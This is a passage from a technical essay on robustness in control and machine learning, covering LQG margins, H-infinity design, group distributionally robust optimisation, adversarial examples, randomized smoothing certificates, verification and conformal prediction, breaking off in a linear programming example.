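A wrong model is more dangerous in a controller than in a filter. A controller acts on a system and then receives the results as its next input, so a small error can grow with each cycle until the system becomes unstable.

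From around 1960, engineers extended Wiener's approach to feedback. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise, and minimises the average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, trace it to Wiener and Kolmogorov. They attribute its popularity partly to its automatic design procedure, and note its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available. A simpler version, for systems where the controller can measure the whole state, also tolerates large errors in the model. It usually stays stable if the actuator, the part that acts on the system, has at least half its assumed strength, with no upper limit.

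Most controllers have to estimate the state from noisy readings. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantee remains in that case, and the whole abstract reads "There are none." The proof is an example with two state variables. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The system is stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$$

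where $\sigma$ is the strength of the random disturbances and $q$ is the weight on deviations compared with control effort. If both are 1, an actuator about 6% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. There is a limit on weaker actuators too, and it also shrinks towards nothing as $\sigma$ and $q$ grow.

Once the system is unstable, its deviations grow without limit. The controller with the lowest average loss under the model therefore has an infinite average loss in a system that differs from the model by a few per cent. LQG averages over the random disturbances but treats the actuator's strength as known.

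Many LQG controllers have ample margins, but Doyle's example shows that optimality does not guarantee them, so the designer has to check each controller separately.

George Zames, a control theorist at McGill University, proposed around 1980 that designers should minimise the worst amplification instead. Let $|G(\omega)|$ be the factor by which the controlled system multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, and let $S(\omega)$ be the share of the disturbance's power at that frequency. For a disturbance of power 1, the average approach and Zames's approach minimise, respectively,

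$$\int |G(\omega)|^2 S(\omega)\,d\omega \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\omega |G(\omega)|$$

The second quantity, the H-infinity norm, does not include $S$, so the designer need not know the spectrum of the disturbances. It also leads to a stability guarantee. Suppose an error in the model acts like an unknown extra feedback path that amplifies signals by at most $\delta$. If the largest amplification by the rest of the system, measured between the ends of that path, is less than $1/\delta$, the whole system will stay stable.

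The guarantee costs average performance. Suppose controller C reduces disturbances to 10% of their size at most frequencies, but multiplies them by 5 in a narrow band that normally contains 1% of their power. Controller D reduces them to 70% at every frequency. For a disturbance of power 1, the average output powers are

$$\text{C: } 0.99 \times 0.1^2 + 0.01 \times 5^2 \approx 0.26, \qquad \text{D: } 0.7^2 = 0.49$$

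D lets through nearly twice as much power as C in normal conditions, but if all the disturbance falls in the narrow band, C's output power is 25 and D's is still 0.49. The method can also sacrifice performance to guard against model errors that could never occur, because a simple bound on amplification usually allows for physically impossible errors. Designers reduce this loss by giving different frequencies different weights, but to choose the weights they must again decide what to expect.

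### The worst of several averages

The H-infinity norm has a second meaning. Its square is the largest average output power over all possible spectra of a disturbance with power 1. Zames's standard is therefore also an average, taken under the worst distribution in a set, as Wald's minimax risk and the robust filter's error are. In general, if $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of input distributions that the designer thinks plausible, the rule is

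$$\text{choose } f \text{ to minimise } \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \sum_x Q(x)\,L(x)$$

Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single distribution, the rule is Wiener's criterion. If it contains every distribution over a set of inputs, one of them puts all its probability on the worst input, so the rule becomes minimax over single inputs. The useful choices of $\mathcal{Q}$ lie between these extremes.

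The tail average, which people in finance call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Machine A always errs by 1, so its tail average is 1 for any fraction. Machine B errs by 50 on 1% of its inputs and is otherwise perfect. Its worst 5% of cases consist of that 1% and another 4% with no error, so its tail average is $(1 \times 50 + 4 \times 0)/5 = 10$.

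| Worst fraction of cases | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 |

The tail average looks like a summary of one distribution, but it is also the largest expected loss over a set of them. For the worst fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_Q \sum_x Q(x)L(x) \quad \text{where } Q(x) \le \frac{P(x)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } x$$

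With $\alpha$ at 5%, an opponent may make any input up to 20 times as common as it was. To do the most harm, the opponent multiplies the probability of the worst input by 20, then does the same to the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1, which takes exactly the worst 5% of the original cases. Against machine B, the opponent raises the share of bad inputs from 1% to 20%, and $0.2 \times 50$ is again 10.

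A designer who uses a 5% tail average therefore guards against any change that makes no input more than 20 times as common as expected. This does not protect against new kinds of input, because their expected frequency was zero and multiplying it by 20 still gives zero.

### Birds on the wrong background

Most machine learning models learn by minimising their average loss over a set of training examples. This applies Wiener's criterion with the examples in place of the input distribution, much as he took his predictor's weights from one recorded flight. It assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Even good results on similar inputs may not show which of several models to use. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives the example of two learned thermometers that both pass the usual tests but whose readings differ by an amount that varies with the temperature.

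In 2019 Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one way in which the assumption fails. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The model has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

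| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model could ignore the birds, judge by the background alone and still be right on 95% of these images. It would be wrong on every image in the two small groups. Researchers call a feature like the background a shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of every possible mixture of the four groups. The average loss over a mixture can't be higher than the loss on its worst group, so the method only has to minimise

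$$\max_g E_{P_g}[L]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$. During training, each group has a weight, which the method multiplies by $e^{\eta L}$ when the model has a loss of $L$ on an image from that group. The model then learns most from the groups with large weights. This is the gunner's method of learning by weights with the sign reversed, because here the imagined opponent is the one who learns.

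At first it barely helped. Large neural networks can fit every training image, and a model with no training errors has no worst group to improve. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the model judges hair colour and the shortcut is the person's sex, ordinary training and group DRO both got only 41.1% of the worst group right on new images. The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large weights in the network or ending the training early. Their best models had these accuracies, in per cent:

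| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Worst group | Group DRO: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Sentences with words such as "never" are often contradictions, so a model can use those words as a shortcut.

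On Waterbirds, group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, by nearly 28 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the group occurs in use. It makes up 1.2% of the training images. If it made up more than roughly 12% of the images in use, and the other groups kept their proportions relative to one another, group DRO would have the better average as well.

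A simpler remedy is to give small groups more weight from the start. Compared with ordinary training, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds but lowered it to 64.8% on MultiNLI. Wald's theory suggests that some fixed set of weights should reproduce the minimax solution, since that solution is usually the best on average for a least favourable distribution. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights exist when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, like Wiener's mean square error. They also gave an example of a loss with several dips, as neural networks have, for which no fixed weights lead to the minimax solution.

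### Shifts that nobody designed

Pasting birds onto backgrounds makes for a controlled experiment, but it doesn't show that real inputs change in the same way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the changes arise in real applications. In some, the test inputs come from new sources, such as hospitals or cameras that supplied no training data. In others, the sources are the same, and the score depends on the group for which the model performs worst.

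In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in images of tissue. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% on images from another hospital. In CivilComments, a model detects abusive online comments. It correctly classified 92.2% of comments on average, but only 56.0% in the worst group, with comments grouped by which kinds of people they mention and whether they are abusive. For reviews on Amazon, Koh and colleagues used a measure similar to the tail average. They ranked reviewers by how accurately the model predicted their star ratings and took the reviewer a tenth of the way up from the bottom. The model's accuracy for that reviewer was 53.8%, compared with 71.9% overall.

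A model may score lower on new inputs because they are harder, rather than because they differ from the inputs it was trained on. In one dataset, models count heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and densely growing wheat is harder to count. To separate the two explanations, Koh and colleagues compared a model trained without fields from the new regions with one trained partly on them, testing both on the same photographs. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so the new fields were not too hard for a model that had seen similar ones.

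The methods designed for such changes helped little. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but on the other nine datasets it did no better than ordinary training, and often worse. At the new hospital, Group DRO scored 68.4%, and two methods that try to make a model ignore differences between sources scored 59.5% and 64.2%. Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of the hospitals it was trained on, but the test hospital was not one of them.

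These results don't show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They also examined real changes that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of location in self-driving car images or a change of user in restaurant reviews, and left these out of the benchmark.

Two measures of poor performance can also rank classifiers differently. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports both worst-group accuracy and a tail average of the loss for one classifier on Waterbirds and another on CivilComments. The Waterbirds classifier has the higher worst-group accuracy, 56.5% against 44.0%, but also the higher tail average, 1.74 against 1.00. Group accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas a few very large mistakes can make a tail average high.

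### Have larger models closed the gap?

Larger models trained on more varied data have greatly raised average accuracy but have not reliably removed the problem. CLIP, a widely used type of model that matches images with descriptions, can sort the Waterbirds pictures without training on any of them. One version gets 75.3% right on average and 47.2% in the worst group, according to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). It evidently learned to associate birds with backgrounds from its general training data.

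Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models of this kind. They measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, because city cars usually appear in front of city scenes and next to objects such as traffic lights. The rank correlation between a model's size and its score would be 1 if larger models always scored higher. It was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

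Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy would have been almost no help in choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did better on ImageNet 25 times but on UrbanCars only 12 times.

The training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to the filtering alone, but the averages also cover different model designs, so some of the difference may have other causes.

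The largest model in that study had 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and none of the models was proprietary. *Melange* (2026) tests models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it measures something different, the gap between a model's fairness scores on text and on images. In one family of models, the gap shrank steadily with size, from 0.345 at 3 billion parameters to 0.098 at 72 billion. Another family showed no clear trend, and its 38-billion-parameter model had the largest gap of all, 0.525. Greater size may help, but these results are no reason to rely on it.

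Newer training methods have done better on the standard tests. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares nine methods, including group DRO and the paper's own, with ordinary training. One, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, gets 90.2% of the worst Waterbirds group right and averages 97.0%, so protecting the worst group sacrifices almost no average accuracy. Some of the remaining errors come from the dataset, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Correcting the labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%.

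Most of these methods need someone to name the shortcut and label the groups. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies a way to avoid the labels. Software edits the training images, for example by replacing the background, and the model learns to give the same answer for the original and edited versions. With automatically generated edits, the method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

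Alavi also explains why removing one shortcut can lower accuracy for some groups. In a simplified model, each feature adds a fixed weight for or against the right answer. Suppose the car itself has weight 2, the background 3 and the nearby object 2. A city car in the countryside, next to a traffic light, gets $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ in favour of the right answer. If the classifier learns to ignore objects, the total falls to $2 - 3 = -1$ and the answer is wrong, because the traffic light had been offsetting part of the misleading background. The lowest total over all groups still rises, from $2-3-2=-3$ to $-1$, so in this simplified model removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

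### The set is also a guess

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces a guess about one distribution with a guess about a set of them. A larger set is more likely to include the real distribution, but guarding against it sacrifices more performance. Sagawa and colleagues chose four groups of birds because using a more general set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can optimise a model for combinations of inputs that would never occur.

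A narrow set can leave out the change that occurs. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group. They trained models on blond men without glasses and tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the ordinary version of the dataset to 59.8%. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, so the average alone would not have revealed the failure. Group DRO is designed to handle any proportion of blond men, but only if they look like the ones in the training data.

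Jo and colleagues then enlarged the set by also letting each training example move a short way, within the network's internal description of the image, in the direction that raises the loss. Someone has to choose the permitted distance, which is larger for smaller groups because a few examples are a poor guide to what a group looks like. This raised the accuracy on blond men with glasses to 72.1%, still 18 points below the method's score on the ordinary dataset.

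The training data can't determine what belongs in the set. If every waterbird in the training images were on water and every landbird on land, a model that classified by the bird and a model that classified by the background would both be right on every image. Nothing in the images would show which feature will stay reliable. Alavi gives a general version of this argument. The missing knowledge has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who knows that birds can fly inland or that hospitals stain tissue differently.

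Even a wrong set of distributions may be better than a single distribution. If the noise power in the filter example were 16, well outside the range from 1 to 9, the gain of 4/13 would give an error of 3.43, compared with 3.20 for the best possible gain and 10.40 for the gain of 0.8. The cautious filter does well here because the designer had allowed for more noise and was wrong only about how much more, whereas the set used in the Group DRO example did not account for glasses at all.

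## Can a machine built on statistics promise anything about a single input?

A patient may know that the model that read their scan gets 97% of scans right. That figure is an average over many people's scans, but the patient wants an assurance about this one. Methods such as group DRO do not provide it, because they only improve the average within each group.

A model can be accurate on average and still fail on an image that looks identical to one it gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found this in networks that read handwritten digits (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Two of the networks misread about 1.6% of new digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, caused them no errors on the digits they had trained on. But when the researchers searched for the changes that most increased a network's loss, changes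 of about 0.06 made it misread every one of those digits. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same kind of search found changes, hardly visible to people, that made a network for photographs label all sorts of pictures as ostriches.

Adversarial images are too rare to affect an average over the input distribution, but an attacker can search for them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why there is nearly always one close to an ordinary image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent dimensions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person, and they fill so much of the space that any photograph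 of a dog is close to some of them. Across 18 networks, the images given a label varied in fewer dimensions when the network was harder to fool, though this correlation doesn't prove that the extra dimensions make networks easier to fool.

Robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands such changes. It is the share of inputs on which the model is right after the worst change $\delta$ of a stated size $\epsilon$:

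$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[f(x+\delta) = g(x) \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy is a worst case around each input, averaged over the input distribution. Inputs are drawn at random, and an opponent then disturbs each one. The smoothed running time of an algorithm reverses these roles, with an opponent choosing the input and random noise disturbing it.

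The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 images in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. In April 2026 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed these results, among others:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% |
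| Highest ordinary accuracy | 95.23% | 68.06% |

On a harder version with 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench had an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

These robust accuracies are measured by running strong attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that they are upper bounds, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. One model on the leaderboard scored 71.28% against the standard attacks and 64.20% against stronger ones. Calculating the exact figure is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every network.

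### Does robustness have to lower accuracy?

The most successful defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the worst permitted change to each image and teaches the model the right answer for the altered image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a typical version takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. They used adversarial training with 300 million artificial images to produce the leaderboard's most robust model.

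Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a model robust may also unavoidably lower its ordinary accuracy. In their example, the right answer is +1 or −1, and each input contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1 and matches the answer 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the answer is +1, or −0.03 if it is −1. One weak clue is nearly worthless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

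An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves the strong clue only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only this clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. Suppose one has an ordinary accuracy of 99%. The strong clue is misleading for 5% of inputs, and since the classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. On the others it must follow the weak clues against the strong one. The attacker now takes the inputs whose strong clue is correct, 95% of the total, and reverses their weak clues. They look exactly like inputs with a misleading strong clue, so the classifier mostly follows the weak clues again and is right on at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is at most

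$$0.95 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 19\%$$

If ordinary accuracy is 96%, the limit rises to 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attacker may change each value by only 0.031. Suppose a classifier gives every image the class of the nearest image in the collection. An attacker who can change each pixel value by less than half of 0.212 can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. A perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for these images, and Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the accuracy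 that robust classifiers lose.

The argument shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from examples. The rule is defined using the positions of all the images in each class, including new ones. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they lacked the data or training methods needed to learn the rule. The leaderboard is consistent with this, since the most robust model is only about one point less accurate than the undefended one, although the robust model had far more training data and the best undefended models now reach nearly 100%. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy seems to come more from the difficulty of learning the rule than from an unavoidable trade-off.

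*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) divides robust error into mistakes a model makes before any attack and mistakes it makes only after somebody alters the image. The most robust model has a robust error of 26.3%, of which 6.3 points are mistakes of the first kind and 20 are of the second, so most of the remaining work is in keeping correct answers stable.

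Some of that 20% may be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues used the results of many training runs to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. They also showed people the attacked images in a small trial, and estimated that people would get only about 90% right too. About a tenth of the images no longer looked like their official label. An attack could change a picture of a horse so that people no longer saw a horse, but "horse" would still be the only correct answer on the test. Robust accuracy is defined on the assumption that no permitted change alters the correct answer, which is false for those images.

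### A vote over noisy copies

An attack that fails does not show that every attack would fail. A certificate does, within stated limits. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the method is to make many copies of the input, add different Gaussian noise to each, let the model classify them all and report the answer with the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the leading answer would get a share $p_A$ of all possible votes and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change to the input shorter than

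$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the winner. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share $p$ of a bell curve below it. For 99% it is 2.33, and for 1% it is −2.33. With noise of 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%,

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$$

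The proof considers the worst model that fits the votes. When an attacker moves the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so the copies that voted for the leader can't all change sides at once. The attacker does best if the 1% of dissenting votes all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the move goes straight towards it. The leader's share then falls to

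$$\Phi\left(2.33 - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1 and 50% after a move of 1.16. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, and for them the share can only fall more slowly. The proof needs no other facts about the network, so the method works for networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate the true vote shares of a large network, so the program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the winner, using the lower bound instead of the observed share reduces the radius from 1.16 to just under 1.15. Even a unanimous vote supports a radius of only about 1.9, because a dissenting share of 0.007% could still be missed in 100,000 votes. With 10,000 copies, the limit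 is about 1.6.

The certificate for a single image is therefore also statistical, but the chance comes from the machine's own noise, as it comes from the random pivots in quicksort. It does not depend on how often such images occur. A user who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to about ten of the radii to be wrong.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the method classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it has risen considerably since 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy copy with an image-generating model, then classify it with a network trained on the copies that the cleaning handles worst.

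| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The later figures come from only 100 images, so each could easily be five points too high or too low. Larger radii also need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the 2019 results, that accuracy fell from 67% with noise of 0.25 to 44% with noise of 1.

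Certificates take a lot of computing. The 2019 method needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical methods still run the network 10,000 to 100,000 times per input, and usually need a network trained on noisy images. The paper's alternative estimates the effect of the noise with a formula that treats most of the network as linear near the input. On small computers it was up to 494 times faster, but the certificate depends on how accurate the approximation is.

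A radius of 1.16 covers less than it may seem to. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels makes a change of length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

so the certificate does not cover the standard RobustBench attack. Nor does it usually cover moving the picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice but which alters many pixel values a great deal. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations, shifts and other stated kinds of change, according to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). Each certificate still covers only the changes that somebody thought to include.

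The radius also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. If 99% of the votes over noisy copies of a cat image are for "dog", the method certifies "dog" with a radius of 1.16. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a user with a new image has no label to check against.

### Proofs about the network itself

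Formal verification aims to remove chance by reasoning about every permitted input. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But if 50 units could be either on or off within the permitted range of inputs, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations, and an exact verifier has to establish that none of them allows a violation. Good verifiers discard most combinations in large batches, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of such units.

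Conservative methods are faster because they calculate limits instead of following each combination. Suppose an input $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1. One unit outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so a simple method gives limits of 0 and 2 for the sum. But only one unit can be on at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1. If the safety limit is 1.5, the network is safe but the method cannot certify it.

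Designers can also build networks that are easy to certify. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* studies Lipschitz networks whose outputs never change by more than the length of the change to the input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a score of $m$, no input change shorter than $m/2$ can overturn the result, because each class's score moves by less than $m/2$. Computing this guaranteed radius takes only one run of the network. The radius is often smaller than the distance to the nearest input that would change the result, and the Lipschitz restriction makes the network harder to train.

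Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods could verify networks of up to about 100,000 units, but only if the networks had been specially trained to be easier to check. Verifiers have since improved. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but large language models have hundreds of billions.

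A model that is easy to verify can be much less accurate. The one model that RobustBench describes as verifiably robust is a small network with five layers. Its designers proved that it is right on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images under any permitted change, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between those figures, a far narrower range than anyone has established for the model at 73.71%. But it gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right. A buyer who expected attacks to be weak or rare would prefer the model at 73.71%, even though that figure is unproved.

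### Sets that usually contain the truth

A certificate of robustness does not show whether the original answer was right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the 1990s, addresses this by replacing the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has a model $f$ that predicts how many days a patient will take to recover. The hospital applies it to 99 past patients whose records played no part in its training, and lists the sizes of the 99 errors in order. Let $q$ be the 90th smallest. For a new patient $x$, the hospital reports every recovery time within $q$ days of the prediction:

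$$C(x) = \{\,y : |y - f(x)| \le q\,\}$$

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, so

$$\Pr\big[\,Y \in C(X)\,\big] \ge 90\%$$

where $X$ is a randomly chosen patient and $Y$ is that patient's actual recovery time. The model can be a neural network or a wild guess. A worse model only makes $q$ larger. For a classifier, the same procedure yields a list of possible labels, such as "horse or deer".

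The 90% is an average over patients and over the past patients the hospital happened to use. With 99 past patients, the true coverage of the finished ranges is typically within about three points of 90%, and with 999 it is within about one. Distribution shift can remove the guarantee altogether.

An average over patients may hide large differences between them. Suppose the errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 3 days for four fifths of patients and 5.7 days for the rest, who perhaps have a second illness. A range of 5.9 days either side of the prediction contains the truth for 95% of the larger group but only 70% of the smaller one:

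$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

The hospital's claim is correct, but patients with a second illness have three times the stated risk of getting a wrong range. Their reports don't show this, because all patients get ranges of the same width.

If the hospital knows about the second illness, it can fix the fault by calibrating each group separately. The larger group then gets a range of 4.9 days either side, and the smaller group gets 9.4 days. Both groups have 90% coverage, and the average width hardly changes. The hospital could also divide patients by age, sex and medical history, which suggests continuing until each patient has 90% coverage individually.

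### No exact guarantee for every individual

No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another in 2014. Suppose a method guarantees that, for every individual input and whatever the distribution, its predicted range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Then the range's average width is infinite for almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly.

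The proof starts with a patient with particular measurements and a group of similar patients, defined so narrowly that it makes up a millionth of the population. A sample of 1,000 past patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from this group. The proof then adds a second population, identical to the real one except that everybody in the group takes exactly 400 days to recover. The two populations would nearly always produce the same data, so the method can't distinguish them.

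In the second population, the patient's range has to include 400 days at least 90% of the time. So in the real population it must include 400 days at least 89.9% of the time, even if patients like this one always recover in a week. The same argument works for 4,000 days or any other number, so the range has no useful limit. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the method's set of possible answers must contain both most of the time.

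A method can satisfy the guarantee while ignoring the patient and giving no useful information. It can draw a random number, then report "any length of time" with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise. Every patient then gets exactly 90% coverage.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the model receives only a patient's blood group, for instance, the hospital can collect enough cases of each group. The theorem also doesn't apply if the designer can assume something about the distribution, such as that similar patients have similar recovery times, which would exclude the imaginary group with its 400 days. Such assumptions are often sensible, but the data cannot confirm them at the finest scale, for the same reason they can't rule out the 400 days.

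A weaker demand is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The hospital can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99%. Only 1% of patients then fall outside their ranges, and even if all of them belong to one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. But the ranges become much wider than they need to be for most patients. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every conceivable group of that size.

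Recent remedies use groups chosen in advance. A method that Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès published in 2025 guarantees coverage for each group, even when the groups overlap, as women and people over 70 do. It fits a limit that depends on which groups the patient belongs to, rather than using one limit $q$ for everybody. It includes the new patient in the fit by trying each possible value of the unknown true answer. The method can also use weights that fade with distance to guarantee coverage on average over people similar to a given patient. In the same year, Konstantina Bairaktari, Jiayun Wu and Steven Wu extended the approach to groups that depend on the answer as well as the input, and to people whose group membership is uncertain.

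As with group DRO, a patient can still belong to a badly served group that nobody listed. Each extra group also needs data. If the hospital calibrates separately for a group with only eight past patients, the 90% rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range has to include every possible value. Nine patients are enough for a finite range, but the largest of their errors then sets its limit.

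### When the answer can be checked

In some tasks, a separate check can establish that one particular answer is correct, however the machine found it. Linear programming is a good example. Suppose a factory wants to maximise $x + y$ subject to

$$x + 2y \le 8, \qquad 3x + y \le 9$$

and a program suggests $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, for a total of 5. The plan is within both limits. To see that no plan does better, multiply the first limit by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, then add them:

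$$(0.4+0.6)\,x + (0.8+0.2)\,y \le 3.2 + 1.8, \quad \text{so} \quad x + y \le 5$$

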